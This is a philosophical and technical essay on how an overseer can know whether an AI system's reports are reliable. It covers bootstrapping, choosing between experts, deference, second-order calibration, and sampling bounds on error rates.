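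Wright (2011), in *Frictional coherentism?*, objects to the final step. A sample supports a general conclusion only if any counterexamples would probably have shown up in it. None could have shown up in Roxanne's list, so even a philosopher who thinks she knew the fuel level each day can object to her conclusion. Barnett would reply that if she is justified in believing that the gauge made no errors in ten days, she can hardly refuse to believe that it is reliable. Their disagreement matters little to the manager, since both agree that her list is no evidence of reliability.

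A ban on all reasoning of this kind might be too strict. Douven and Kelp (2013), in *Proper bootstrapping*, argue that fairly modest restrictions are enough to block the objection to reliabilism. Suppose the system reports that change 12 is safe and later reports that change 40 closed a security hole that change 12 opened. At least one of these statements is false, and the manager can see this without reading any code. If she searches a year of reports for such contradictions and finds none, she has learned a little about the system from its reports alone, because the search could have found some. This evidence is limited, since a system can be consistent and still be wrong.

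### Easy knowledge and Sosa's dilemma

Bootstrapping is one form of what the philosopher Stewart Cohen called the problem of easy knowledge. Another form needs only one observation. A person looks at a wall, comes to believe it is red, and deduces that it isn't a white wall under a red light. The deduction is valid, but a white wall under a red light would have looked the same to her. Similarly, the manager might read that change 417 is safe and deduce that the system has not overlooked a security hole in it.

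Sosa, in a passage Wright quotes, presents the problem as a dilemma about the principle that a source can give a person knowledge only if she knows that the source is reliable. If we accept the principle, we seem to reason in a circle, because we could learn that our senses are reliable only by using them. If we reject it, we seem to allow easy knowledge.

One possible solution is that a person need not know that a source is reliable, but must presuppose it "correctly and justifiedly". Sosa thinks this hardly helps. He allows the presupposition to be implicit, but it still needs a rational basis and can be more or less competent, so it amounts to a kind of "quasi-knowledge". He is more sympathetic to the idea that beliefs can gain support from how well they fit together. He also distinguishes animal knowledge, which is just apt belief, from reflective knowledge, which requires an apt view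 of how one knows. A person might begin with animal knowledge from her senses and acquire reflective knowledge as she builds a coherent picture of the world and her place in it. Cohen's own solution also uses this distinction, while Peter Markie, in *Easy knowledge*, offers solutions that do not need it.

Wright objects that Sosa overlooks a kind of justification that doesn't depend on evidence. Every inquiry has presuppositions. Someone who looks at a clock presupposes that it hasn't stopped, and if she checks it against another clock, she presupposes the same about that one. Wright concludes that we may rationally trust in some presuppositions without evidence. He revises the principle to say that a source can give a person knowledge only if she knows, or may rationally trust, that it is reliable. Since she must have this trust before she uses the source, she can't acquire it by bootstrapping.

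This is of limited help to the manager. Wright says that being entitled to a presupposition, in his sense, has no direct connection with how likely it is to be true. Two managers might be equally entitled to trust their systems even if one system is right 99% of the time and the other 60%. At best they are permitted to trust their systems, but they don't thereby know that their trust is apt. Wright's main argument also applies best when further checking would be useless, as when we try to justify a basic rule of logic by using that rule. If the manager hires an engineer to check some reports, she has to presuppose that the engineer is competent, but she probably has better reason to believe this than to believe that an untested system is reliable.

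Coherence doesn't show the overseer that the system is reliable either, if everything she compares comes from the system. A thousand reports of "safe" would agree with one another even if the system were unreliable. Coherence counts for more when the reports also fit what she learned in other ways, such as whether invoices still print and what the engineer found.

Some philosophers accept circular reasoning about the senses. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, William Alston held that we can use perception to build up a track record for perception, provided that we need no prior justification for thinking it reliable. Barnett mentions James Van Cleve's argument that we may have to allow such reasoning to avoid an implausible scepticism. Both positions are easier to accept when the only alternative is to know almost nothing. If the manager requires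 independent evidence before trusting an AI system, she loses whatever she could have learned from it in the meantime, but she can still rely on her senses and her colleagues. She can therefore require such evidence for AI systems and not for her senses without inconsistency. Under that requirement, though, many overseers would not know that the reports they act on are true.

### Choosing between experts

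People rely on human experts whose work they cannot check, so the manager might learn from how they choose those experts. The philosopher John Hardwig called such reliance "blind". Goldman replies that a novice who lacks an expert's reasons for a conclusion can still have reasons to think that the expert has good ones. He lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use to choose between two experts who disagree: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge them (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

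A novice usually can't tell whether an expert's premises are true, but she may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other has no reply. Goldman thinks this can be a sign of greater expertise, though he warns that a polished debater can look like an expert. This evidence is weaker still with language models, because they write fluently whether or not they are right. Karnatak and colleagues cite research in which users treated fluent, confident writing as a sign of credibility even when it was not evidence of accuracy.

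If a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, their agreement gives a novice no further reason to believe him. A second opinion adds something only if the person giving it is more likely to agree with the first expert when that expert is right than when he is wrong. Asking another copy of the same AI system therefore helps little if the copies tend to make the same mistakes. When a system reports on a code change, an engineer who reads the code can add something, but one who approves the change after reading only the system's summary adds little.

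A patient can learn something from a doctor's degree about skills that nobody has tested on her illness. A manager may learn less from an AI system's test scores, because such systems can do impressively on some tasks and fail unexpectedly on similar ones. Credentials can also mislead. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) mentions Zholia Alemi, whose patients presumably assumed that somebody had checked her credentials, but who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualifications.

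**Interests.** Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on cancer drugs. When non-profit organisations paid for the research, 38% of the reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% when drug companies paid. Evidence about interests is perhaps the easiest kind for the manager to use. She can discount the vendor's own accuracy figures without knowing any programming, though she still won't know the true figures.

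Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the novice's best evidence. In 2000, only an expert could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see who was right. Novices can also see whether a repair makes a broken car run again. The manager can build a similar record for the system's reports about visible faults, but that record may be weak evidence of how well the system finds security holes.

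Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, gives an example of another limit. If a mechanic fits new brake pads and they work, the driver has evidence that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that the car needed new ones. Likewise, if an AI system reports a security hole and writes a fix, and the program still runs, the manager has evidence that the system can write working code, but not that there was a hole.

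### Extending trust

Levy's more general objection to Goldman is that these criteria cannot give a novice a secure basis for trust, though he agrees that people use them and that they can be helpful. In any serious dispute, both sides have credentials and supporters, and each accuses the other of bias. Judging whether the experts on one side are sufficiently independent takes detailed knowledge of their field, because scientists constantly and properly rely on one another. Levy compares a novice who tries to settle such questions to an "epistemic trespasser", an expert who passes judgement on a field outside their own.

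According to Levy, people extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts well-known universities comes to trust the researchers those universities employ. Climate sceptics do the same with the institutions they trust. They may check credentials as carefully as anyone else, and if they go wrong, it is because they started from unreliable institutions.

Duc, Hiernaux and Sartenaer accused Levy of radical scepticism about whether novices can learn from experts. Levy replied in *Knowledge about skepticism* (*Erkenntnis*, 2026) that they had misread him. He accepts that novices can gain knowledge from experts and be rationally justified in it, but he claims that Goldman's criteria are ways of extending trust and cannot replace it.

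Suppose the manager reads that an independent laboratory found 98% of the system's reports to be true. On Levy's view, she extends her trust in the laboratory to the system. If the vendor secretly ran the laboratory, she could reason the same way and be wrong. Levy is probably right that no checklist would remove this risk. But extending trust is still much better than bootstrapping. An honest laboratory would have published a lower figure if the system had done worse, so the manager's confidence depends on how the system performed. Her evidence has to be independent of the system, but it can still rest on trust in another source. If she aptly trusts the laboratory, she may also know that her trust in the system is apt, even though she could not prove it to someone who doubted the laboratory.

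Levy's pessimism may also be less warranted for AI systems than for the disputes he discusses. He argues that if an expert's record were easy to understand, people would already have used it to settle the dispute. That is plausible for climate science, where the argument has gone on for decades and some participants try to confuse the public, but a company that bought an AI system last month may not have looked for a record yet. His remedy, making signs of trustworthiness match reliability more closely, also seems suited to a product that laboratories can test. He compares it to the development of trade associations and stock exchanges once buyers could no longer rely on a seller's personal reputation.

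### A good record or an explanation

In *Trust, Explainability and AI*, Baron (2025) argues that a good record can be enough for trust even if nobody can explain how the system reaches its conclusions. He accepts that some kinds of trust require an explanation, but thinks that these are the wrong kinds to have in AI and that the kinds that do suit AI don't require one. According to Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, Baron holds that we can appropriately trust an unexplainable system if we have a sound inductive basis, while Ning Fan replies that a system's opacity disqualifies it as an object of trust. Robertson argues that Baron's case is stronger than Fan allows.

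A record of success can be enough to make trust reasonable, as it was during the decades when people took aspirin before anyone knew how it relieved pain. But a record is mainly evidence about cases like those already in it. Suppose a system has learned to judge changes largely by who wrote them, because the company's senior programmers rarely make mistakes. Its record might be excellent until a senior programmer starts working in an unfamiliar language and makes mistakes that the system misses. Someone who knew how the system worked could have predicted this before it showed up in the record.

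An explanation would not directly help the manager much, because she couldn't tell a good one from a bad one. If the system wrote the explanation itself, she would have one more report to check. But she doesn't meet Baron's condition either, because she has no sound inductive basis as long as nobody has compared the system's reports with the truth. A record built by bootstrapping looks like such a basis but isn't one. The dispute matters more to an overseer who has a properly tested system that nobody can explain.

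Durán and Pozzi describe computational reliabilism, a position close to Baron's that Juan Durán and Nico Formanek set out in 2018. Durán and Pozzi contrast it with transparency, which means revealing how an algorithm works inside. Computational reliabilists accept that the algorithm is opaque and justify belief in its outputs by "reliability indicators". These concern how technically robust the system is, how well it fits established scientific practice with computers, and how scientists collectively come to accept results. For the coding system, an engineer might check whether it gives the same verdict after someone renames the variables, whether its developers tested it by accepted methods, and whether other specialists have examined and accepted the tests.

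All of this is possible without the manager knowing which of her own 1,000 reports are true, but someone must have compared the system with known answers at some point, because a robust system can be wrong in the same way every time. She would also have to take other people's word for most of the indicators, so Levy's point applies here too.

### Trust through an intermediary

A patient who can't check an AI system's reading of her scan may leave the checking to her doctor. If the doctor examines the scan too, the patient mostly has to trust the doctor, much as she would if the doctor had used a microscope. A manager might rely on an engineer in the same way to check an AI system's report.

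Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, explains why the usual basis for trust among scientists may not extend to AI systems. Scientists often depend on colleagues whose work they can't check. Many philosophers think this is acceptable because the colleagues are responsible agents and institutions such as peer review keep watch over them. On this view, scientists can also rely on an instrument they don't understand, as long as someone trustworthy understands it and takes responsibility for it. But many AI systems are too fast and complex for anyone to follow how they reach their results. The system can't take responsibility, and no person understands it well enough to do so in the usual way. Some philosophers respond by focusing on reliability, and others by treating the person and the AI system as a single extended agent for which the person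 answers. Koskinen argues that neither response fits the accepted view of trust in science.

Koskinen's argument creates a serious problem for that view, but an intermediary may not need to understand a system's inner workings to be useful. A doctor who has compared the system's readings with biopsy results for 500 patients may have no idea how it works, but she knows how often it is right on patients like hers and can tell them. A doctor who only signs and forwards the reading adds somebody to blame. That may give her a reason to be careful, but care won't make the reading more accurate if she can't check it. The two doctors may look the same to the patient, who then faces Goldman's problem of deciding which expert to trust.

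The system can also influence the intermediary's own judgement. Durán and Pozzi give the example of NarxCare, which doctors in the United States use to estimate a patient's risk of misusing opioids. A high score can lead a doctor to doubt the patient's account of their pain. The doctor is then not an independent check on the system, because its score has influenced whom she believes.

### When to defer

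An overseer who has good reason to think a system reliable must still decide how much weight to give her own opinion. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) compares two answers. "AI preemptionism" is the view that a user should replace her own reasons with the output of a system she correctly recognises as an authority. The "total evidence" view, which Lange prefers, is that she should weigh the output together with her own reasons.

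The argument for preemptionism is that people who mix in their own opinions tend to do worse than people who only follow the better source. Suppose the system calls 1,000 changes safe and is right about 950. The manager also has a hunch about each change, and her hunches are right 60% of the time for safe and unsafe changes alike. If she rejects every change she suspects is unsafe, she will avoid 30 of the 50 unsafe changes but also reject 380 of the 950 safe ones.

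Lange worries that preemptionism encourages people to assume that the system's output already reflects everything they know. A doctor who replaces her own reasoning with an unexplained diagnosis may also be left with no reasons at all. Under the total evidence view, the manager should still usually do what a preemptionist would unless the stakes are high, because her suspicion of a change lowers the chance that it is safe only from 95% to about 93%. The two views recommend different actions when she has important information that the system lacks, for example that a programmer deleted the security tests the night before.

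Lange proposes that users defer to a recognised authority by default, but withhold or reconsider deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the domain for which somebody has validated the system.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

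The manager can watch for some of these without reading code. She can ask the vendor whether anyone has tested the system on payment software and notice when the engineer disagrees with it. This would give her part of the second-order competence that Carter requires, because she would sometimes recognise that she is near the limits of what she can trust aptly.

Karnatak and colleagues include "epistemic humility" among their conditions for trustworthiness. This condition requires a system to show the limits of its reliability while the user is deciding whether to rely on it. That could help the manager a great deal if the system's warnings appeared in the right places. But she would also have to take a warning, or the lack of one, on trust until somebody had tested it.

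Lange's default also applies only to a system that the user has correctly recognised as an authority, and he sets aside the question of how she can recognise one. The default therefore does not yet apply to a manager whose only evidence is the system's own reports, however carefully she watches for the exceptions.

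## Second-order calibration and what it guarantees

An AI system that attaches a confidence to each report could also attach an estimate of its own ignorance. Second-order calibration is stricter than ordinary calibration, which only concerns how often the reports at each confidence are true. It also requires the system to estimate its ignorance, and requires those estimates to be right on average. A system with this property could help the manager decide which reports to send to an engineer, although for some kinds of report the estimate would add no information beyond the confidence.

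### Two reasons for a 50% forecast

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem using a model that estimates from an X-ray how likely it is that a bone needs a cast. Suppose it gives a 50% probability to each of 1,000 scans. The scans might all be ambiguous, so that half of all doctors would order a cast for any one of them. Or 500 scans might clearly show that a cast is needed and the other 500 that it isn't, but the model can't tell which are which.

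In this example, the true probability for a scan is the share of doctors who would order a cast for it. It is 50% for every ambiguous scan, and either 0% or 100% for a clear one. If one doctor looks at each scan, about 500 of the 1,000 will get the answer "cast" whether the scans are ambiguous or clear, so the model is calibrated either way. But a better model could get every clear scan right, while no model could improve on 50% for the ambiguous ones. Researchers call uncertainty in the cases themselves aleatoric (noise) and uncertainty from the model's limits epistemic (ignorance).

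A second doctor who reads each scan independently makes it possible to tell whether the scans are ambiguous or clear. With only one doctor per scan, even a million scans would produce about 500,000 casts in either case. The table shows the expected answers for 1,000 scans and adds a case in between, where half the scans have a true probability of 80% and half have 20%.

| | All ambiguous | Half at 80%, half at 20% | All clear |
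|---|---|---|---|
| Both say no cast (00) | 250 | 340 | 500 |
| Only the second says cast (01) | 250 | 160 | 0 |
| Only the first says cast (10) | 250 | 160 | 0 |
| Both say cast (11) | 250 | 340 | 500 |
| Covariance of the two answers | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

The covariance is the share of scans for which both doctors say "cast", minus the share we would expect if their answers were independent, which is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. For the ambiguous scans the actual share is 0.25, so the covariance is 0. For the clear scans it is 0.5, so the covariance is 0.25.

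The covariance measures the model's ignorance because it equals the variance of the true probabilities. If a scan has true probability *p*, two independent doctors will both say "cast" with probability *p*². Averaging over all the scans that the model treats alike gives

covariance = E[*p*²] − (E[*p*])² = Var(*p*).

Nobody ever observes *p* for a particular scan, but pairs of answers reveal how much it varies from scan to scan. The rest of the uncertainty is noise. The total variance of a single answer is 0.25 in all three columns, and it divides into

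E[*p*(1 − *p*)] + Var(*p*),

which comes to 0.25 + 0 for the ambiguous scans, 0.16 + 0.09 for the ones in between, and 0 + 0.25 for the clear ones.

### Splitting uncertainty into noise and ignorance

An ordinary predictor gives one probability for each case, while a higher-order predictor gives a distribution over probabilities, which Ahdritz and colleagues call a mixture. For a clear scan it might give "equally likely to be 0% or 100%", and for an ambiguous one "certainly 50%". We can turn a group of separately trained models into a higher-order predictor by treating the spread of their answers as a mixture, but nothing guarantees that this spread matches anything in the world.

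A level set consists of all the cases for which the predictor gives the same output. A predictor is higher-order calibrated if, in every level set, the mixture it predicts is the mixture of true probabilities that actually occurs there. Second-order calibration, which Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, defined, asks for less. The predictor states a mean *m* and a variance *σ*², and for every level set

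*m* = E[*p*] and *σ*² = Var(*p*).

With more than two possible answers, the predictor must also get the covariances between their probabilities right.

The main theorem of Ahdritz and colleagues concerns a standard way of splitting uncertainty. It uses entropy, which for a yes-or-no question is 1 bit when the chances are even and 0 when the answer is certain. If H is entropy and *p̄* is the mean of the predicted mixture, then

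H(*p̄*) = E[H(*p*)] + (H(*p̄*) − E[H(*p*)]).

The left side is the total uncertainty, the first term on the right is the estimated noise, and the term in brackets is the estimated ignorance. This equation is an arithmetic identity, so it holds for any mixture, however badly chosen. By the theorem, if the predictor is higher-order calibrated, the estimated noise equals the average real noise in the level set, and the estimated ignorance equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distributions and their mean. For the scans at 80% and 20%, the 1 bit of total uncertainty splits into about 0.72 bits of noise and 0.28 bits of ignorance. The theorem requires no assumptions about the data. If we measure uncertainty by variance instead of entropy, second-order calibration is enough for the same guarantee.

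The guarantee holds only on average over a level set. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 scans are ambiguous and 400 are clear, with the clear ones evenly divided between positive and negative. Measured by variance, the average noise is 0.15 and the ignorance is 0.10. A calibrated predictor gives these two figures for every scan, although the ambiguous scans have noise of 0.25 and the clear ones have none. The predictor can't do better without distinguishing the scans, and if it could distinguish them, they would not be in the same level set.

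A correct noise estimate doesn't make the answers correct either. Ahdritz and colleagues describe a predictor that is always certain of one answer, in a world where every case has one clear answer. It correctly estimates the noise as zero, but it may choose the wrong answer every time. Such a predictor isn't higher-order calibrated, though a vendor could truthfully advertise its noise estimates as accurate.

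### Learning from pairs of answers

Johnson and colleagues found a way to train a model towards second-order calibration. They collect two independent answers for each case and train the model to predict the first without help and the second after seeing the first. They compare this to a student who peeks at a neighbour's paper. A student who knows the material gains nothing from peeking, so the amount that seeing the first answer improves the prediction of the second shows how much information the model was missing. They call using the first answer "cheating", and they want the model to do it whenever it helps.

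They prove that a model is calibrated in the ordinary sense about pairs if and only if the predictions it implies for single answers are second-order calibrated. Familiar methods for making models calibrated therefore also work here, as long as the training data contain pairs. The estimated ignorance about an answer *y* is

V(*y*) = P(*y*) × [P(*y* again, after seeing *y*) − P(*y*)].

For an ambiguous scan, the chance that a second doctor says "cast" stays at 50% after one doctor says it, so V = 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0. For a clear scan, the chance rises to 100%, so V = 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. These are the covariances in the table. After training, the model scores its own answer twice, once without help and once as if an expert had already given that answer, so it doesn't need a real second answer.

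V also limits how far the model's probabilities are likely to be from the true ones. If a calibrated model gives 50% with V = 0.0005, the true probability is between 40% and 60% in at least 95% of such cases.

For written answers, Johnson and colleagues use the ratio of the two scores, P(*y*) divided by P(*y* again, after seeing *y*). A model may give a sentence a low probability because the sentence might be false, or just because there are many other ways to say the same thing, and the ratio helps distinguish these cases. They trained a small language model to make true statements about the digits of π, with early digits appearing more often in training than late ones. The model had learned that the 236th digit is eight, and it gave the sentence "That's eight" a probability of about 5.7% before seeing it and 5.5% after, so the ratio was about 1. It had not learned the 2,506th digit, and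 the probability it gave a sentence saying that digit was six rose from about 1.0% to 3.3%, a ratio of 0.29. If the model is calibrated, at most 71% of answers with that ratio should be false.

The share of false statements was usually a little below this limit, as the theory predicts. Filtering answers by the ratio also left about as few false statements as the other methods Johnson and colleagues tried, or fewer. But some ratios were above 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and a few garbled sentences scored in the thousands. An overseer who saw only the scores, and took a high score to mean high confidence, would have trusted those garbled sentences. Johnson and colleagues suggest rejecting any answer whose ratio is far from 1 in either direction.

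Their most informative test used CIFAR-10H, a collection of small photographs, each of which more than 50 people sorted into one of ten categories, such as truck or deer. With that many labels per photograph, the researchers could compare each model's estimate of its ignorance with how far its probabilities were from those of the human labellers. The two models trained on pairs had second-order calibration errors of 0.009 and 0.018, while the best of the other methods, an ensemble of eight networks, had 0.039. On a harder version with extra categories and scrambled pixels, the errors were 0.011 and 0.022, compared with 0.089 for the best of the other methods.

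The ensemble's estimate of its ignorance stayed at 0.014, while its actual squared error rose from 0.053 on the ordinary photographs to 0.148 on the harder ones. All eight networks missed the same things, so their predictions still agreed. The better of the models trained on pairs estimated 0.054 on the ordinary photographs and 0.153 on the harder ones, and its actual errors were 0.052 and 0.150. Training on pairs did not reduce its accuracy on the ordinary photographs, where it and the ensemble both identified 94.9% correctly.

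In another test, a model learned from expert routes across a frozen lake with one unsafe patch. The experts always knew where the patch was, but the model could see it only half the time. A model that just imitated the experts would sometimes cross the lake without knowing where the patch was. When the researchers rejected routes whose ratio was far from 1, the model still took shortcuts when the patch was visible, and went around the lake when it was hidden. This is encouraging, but the lake was a simple simulated grid, and the experts' routes came in pairs that shared the same unsafe patch. Such pairs may be hard to find outside a simulation.

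### How many labels it takes

Two labels per case are enough to find the mean and variance of the true probabilities, but not the whole mixture. Suppose half the cases in a level set have a true probability of 30% and half have 70%. In another level set, 84% of cases have a true probability of 50%, 8% have 0% and 8% have 100%. Both level sets have a mean of 50% and a variance of 0.04, so in both, two doctors would agree on a cast 29% of the time, agree on no cast 29% of the time, and disagree 42% of the time. Pairs of labels therefore can't distinguish the level set that contains some completely clear cases from the one that contains none.

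Tests with real and simulated data show the same limit. In a credit-risk test in *ProbabilityBench* (2026), which supplies exact probabilities for comparison, a predictor fitted with two labels per case had an error of 0.017 on the distribution of label pairs but 0.144 on the full mixture. Two yes-or-no labels can only show a share of 0, ½ or 1, so a predictor that uses those shares as the true probabilities will treat a perfectly ambiguous group of cases as partly clear.

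Ahdritz and colleagues, also using CIFAR-10H, measured how much additional labels help. The average error in the estimated noise, measured by entropy, was 0.501 with one label per photograph, 0.307 with two, 0.088 with ten and 0.026 with fifty. An ensemble's error was 0.308, about the same as with two labels. The tests by Johnson and colleagues, in which pairs succeeded, measured variance instead. Pairs of labels determine variance, but entropy depends on more of the mixture.

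*The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues, 2026) shows how accurately one can estimate a predictor's second-order calibration error from *n* cases with two labels each. The error of the estimate shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, so four times as many cases halve it. The paper also proves that no method can do better in the worst case, apart from a factor that grows very slowly with *n*. The same rate holds for ordinary calibration, so second-order calibration, though stricter, isn't much harder to test once each case has two labels.

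This result applies to a predictor whose outputs have a small amount of random noise added. Without the noise, or another restriction such as sorting the outputs into a fixed number of bins, the worst-case error may not shrink no matter how many cases one collects. This is partly because a predictor may give almost every case a slightly different score. Each level set then contains a single case, so there is nothing to average over.

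Pairs can also correct a badly calibrated predictor. In a simulation, Ciosek and colleagues took an ensemble whose estimated ignorance barely correlated with its real ignorance (0.10). Correcting it with 20,000 pairs raised the correlation to 0.74 and reduced the second-order calibration error from 0.37 to 0.04.

Ciosek and colleagues also tested whether such a correction would help an auditor find items on which two people would disagree, using real votes by crowd workers on the sentiment of statements about the weather. When the auditor could check 5% of the items, the second-order method found 46.4 disagreements per 100 items checked. A correction for ordinary calibration found 30.9, and an auditor with perfect knowledge of the votes would have found 49.8. But the researchers built the groups of items and the scores themselves, so that telling the groups apart required both the mean and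 the ignorance score. The test shows that the method can use information that ordinary calibration discards, but it gives little evidence of how often an auditor would have such information.

### What an estimate of ignorance adds to a confidence

*Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proves that, for predictors with a property called epistemic calibration, a report with low stated ignorance is no more likely to be true than another report given with the same confidence. A predictor has this property if, among all cases that get the same predicted mixture, the outcome occurs as often as the mixture's mean implies. The spread of the mixture therefore carries no information about the outcome beyond what the mean provides. For example, if two groups of reports both have a mean of 90%, then 90% of each group will be true, even if one has a wide spread and the other has none.

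Hoarau presents this as an impossibility theorem because it means the spread of such a predictor can't reveal a bias in its mean. The theorem complements other researchers' argument that estimates based on spread are incomplete because they miss errors shared by all versions of a model.

Epistemic calibration differs from the second-order calibration that Johnson and Ahdritz study, and it can be tested with one label per case. A predictor that gives "equally likely to be 0% or 100%" for every X-ray passes Hoarau's test on both the clear scans and the ambiguous ones, because half the scans in each group get a cast. But it isn't second-order calibrated on the ambiguous scans, where every scan has a true probability of 50%. The conclusion about single outcomes also holds for second-order calibration, because a second-order calibrated predictor has the right mean in every level set too.

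A manager can use a system's stated ignorance to decide where to seek another opinion, though not to choose between two equally confident reports. Suppose a system gives a 50% chance that engineers would approve each of 200 design changes. Engineers would be evenly split on each of the first 100. They would be unanimous on each of the other 100, but the system can't predict whether they would approve or reject it. If the manager asks one engineer about a change in the second group, she learns what every engineer would say, whereas in the first group she learns only what that engineer thinks. A second-order calibrated system that distinguished the two groups would let her reserve the engineer's time for the second.

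The reports that concern her most are different, because a change either contains a security hole or it doesn't. The true probability that report 417 is correct is therefore 0 or 1, and all the uncertainty comes from ignorance. If the system gives 90% confidence, the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, which she can calculate from the 90% alone. Ciosek and colleagues use this special case in one of their arguments, where the second-order calibration error is twice the ordinary one. Second-order calibration therefore adds nothing to ordinary calibration for yes-or-no reports about matters of fact. It can still help when a system writes its reports in free text, as in the test with digits of π, or when it predicts something that really varies, such as whether a customer will complain about a new invoice.

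### Where the labels come from

Second-order calibration can serve as a guarantee only if cases like the ones in question have several independent labels each. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement is unavoidable. With only one label per case, nobody can rule out that every apparently ambiguous scan is really a clear one that the model has failed to recognise. Barber proved in 2020 that, without assumptions about the data, any method that uses single labels to put a range around the true probability must give a range that usually includes 0 or 1. Johnson and colleagues show that a separate set of cases with two labels each removes this obstacle. They can use it to turn even a poor estimate of ignorance into ranges that are correct for most cases, although the ranges may be wide.

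Some events happen only once, such as a patient's health outcome, which is Ahdritz and colleagues' example, or an attacker breaking into a company through change 417. A developer can ask several engineers about the change, but their labels are opinions. If every engineer would overlook a certain kind of hole, their labels will agree, and a system could be perfectly second-order calibrated about engineers' opinions while being wrong about safety. A developer can also get many labels cheaply by questioning a larger AI model repeatedly, which Ahdritz and colleagues mention as a suitable use of their method. The guarantee then concerns what the larger model would answer. A vendor could truthfully tell the manager that its system is second-order calibrated even if nobody had compared the system's predictions with the facts.

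The labels must also be independent. Suppose the scans are all ambiguous, but the second doctor copies the first doctor's answer 40% of the time. Both will say "cast" for 35% of the scans instead of 25%, and the covariance will be 0.10. Anyone who assumed the answers were independent would wrongly conclude that the model was missing something.

Even a sound test may not apply to the manager's own cases. Suppose the model from the level set with 600 ambiguous scans and 400 clear ones moves to a hospital where 100 are ambiguous and 900 are clear. Half the scans still get a cast, so the 50% forecast remains correct. But the real ignorance has risen from 0.10 to 0.225, while the model's estimate is still 0.10. Someone who monitored only ordinary calibration would not notice this error.

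Even with this mathematics, therefore, the overseer can have a guarantee about facts only if somebody has had the ground truth for comparable cases. An independent laboratory could use such cases to test the system's estimates of its own ignorance, just as it could measure the system's reliability. Without such a test, a system that prints "ignorance: 0.02" beside each report gives her another number she can't check.

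### Two neighbouring ideas

Two other ideas in the theory of trust sound like second-order calibration. One is Carter's second-order trust competence, the ability to judge when one's own trust would be apt. The other is metacognitive sensitivity, how well someone's confidence separates their correct answers from their incorrect ones.

| Idea | Who or what has it | What the manager would gain |
|---|---|---|
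| Second-order calibration | An AI system | An idea of where another opinion would settle something |
| Metacognitive sensitivity | A person or an AI system | A way to put reports in order, so that an engineer can check the doubtful ones first |
| Second-order trust competence | The manager herself | Sound decisions about when to rely on the system at all |

A system can be second-order calibrated without any metacognitive sensitivity. This would happen if 900 of its 1,000 reports were true and it gave every report 90% confidence and an ignorance of 0.09. A second system might give 60% confidence to each of the 900 true reports and 55% to each of the 100 false ones. It would be badly calibrated, but its confidence would separate true reports from false ones perfectly. The manager would probably prefer the second system if someone with access to the truth had told her to reject everything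 below 60%. Without that advice, she would see only a system that seemed unsure of every report.

Neither property of the system gives the manager second-order trust competence. She might ignore the system's estimates, as Sherlock ignored his own judgement, or follow them for a kind of change where they are worthless. Good estimates would help her judge when to trust the system, but she would first have to judge whether to trust the estimates.

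## Estimating reliability when few reports can be checked

An overseer can put a limit on a system's error rate by having someone check a small random sample of its reports. Suppose the manager pays a specialist to check 60 of the month's 1,000 reports, which she picks by lottery, and he finds that all 60 are true. If a share *p* of the system's reports are false, the chance that *n* randomly picked reports are all true is

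(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 5% of reports were false, 60 checks would all come out clean only 4.6% of the time, and with more false reports this would be rarer still. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which a clean result would have exactly a 5% chance. To find it, we set (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and take logarithms. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* when *p* is small,

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Sixty checks that find no false reports therefore give a bound of about 5%, and 300 give about 1%. If the specialist found one false report among the 60, the bound would rise to about 7.7%.

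The 5% bound means that a system with a higher error rate would rarely have passed all 60 checks. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the error rate is below 5%, because that chance also depends on what the manager had reason to believe beforehand. Still, unlike a record built by bootstrapping, this one could have shown errors, and she can interpret it without reading any code. But she needs a good specialist. If he notices only 70% of false reports, 60 clean checks give a bound of 7% instead of 5%, and they give no bound on security holes of a kind he always misses.

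### Rare failures

An error rate of 1% would still mean ten false reports a month. If a single false report could ruin the company, the manager might want to know that fewer than one in 100,000 is false. That would take about 300,000 checks without finding a false report, which means checking every report the system sends for 25 years.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) makes a similar argument about software that controls aircraft and nuclear reactors. One requirement it considers is a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A program that just met this requirement would fail about once in 10 billion hours, so engineers testing one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, for the first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years.

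Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated that if a program has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, someone who started with no opinion about its reliability should give it a *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*) chance of running for another *t* hours without failing. Its chance of running for another *t*₀ hours is therefore even. By the same reasoning, after 300 checks that found no false reports, the manager would still face roughly an even chance of at least one false report in the next 300.

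Finding and fixing errors doesn't get around the problem, because the most frequent errors tend to show up first, leaving rarer ones. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from testing a command and control system, the total testing time at the 40th failure was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. By the 130th failure, it was 70 times. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures would show that it hadn't.

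A vendor's good record is only limited evidence that its next system will be reliable. If all ten of its previous systems met some standard, and we knew nothing else, Littlewood and Strigini's formula would give the next one an 11 in 12 chance of meeting it, provided it was similar to the others. Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either accept less strict requirements or stop expecting tests to show that they have met the strict ones. Proof checkers are another option, but only for properties that someone can state exactly.

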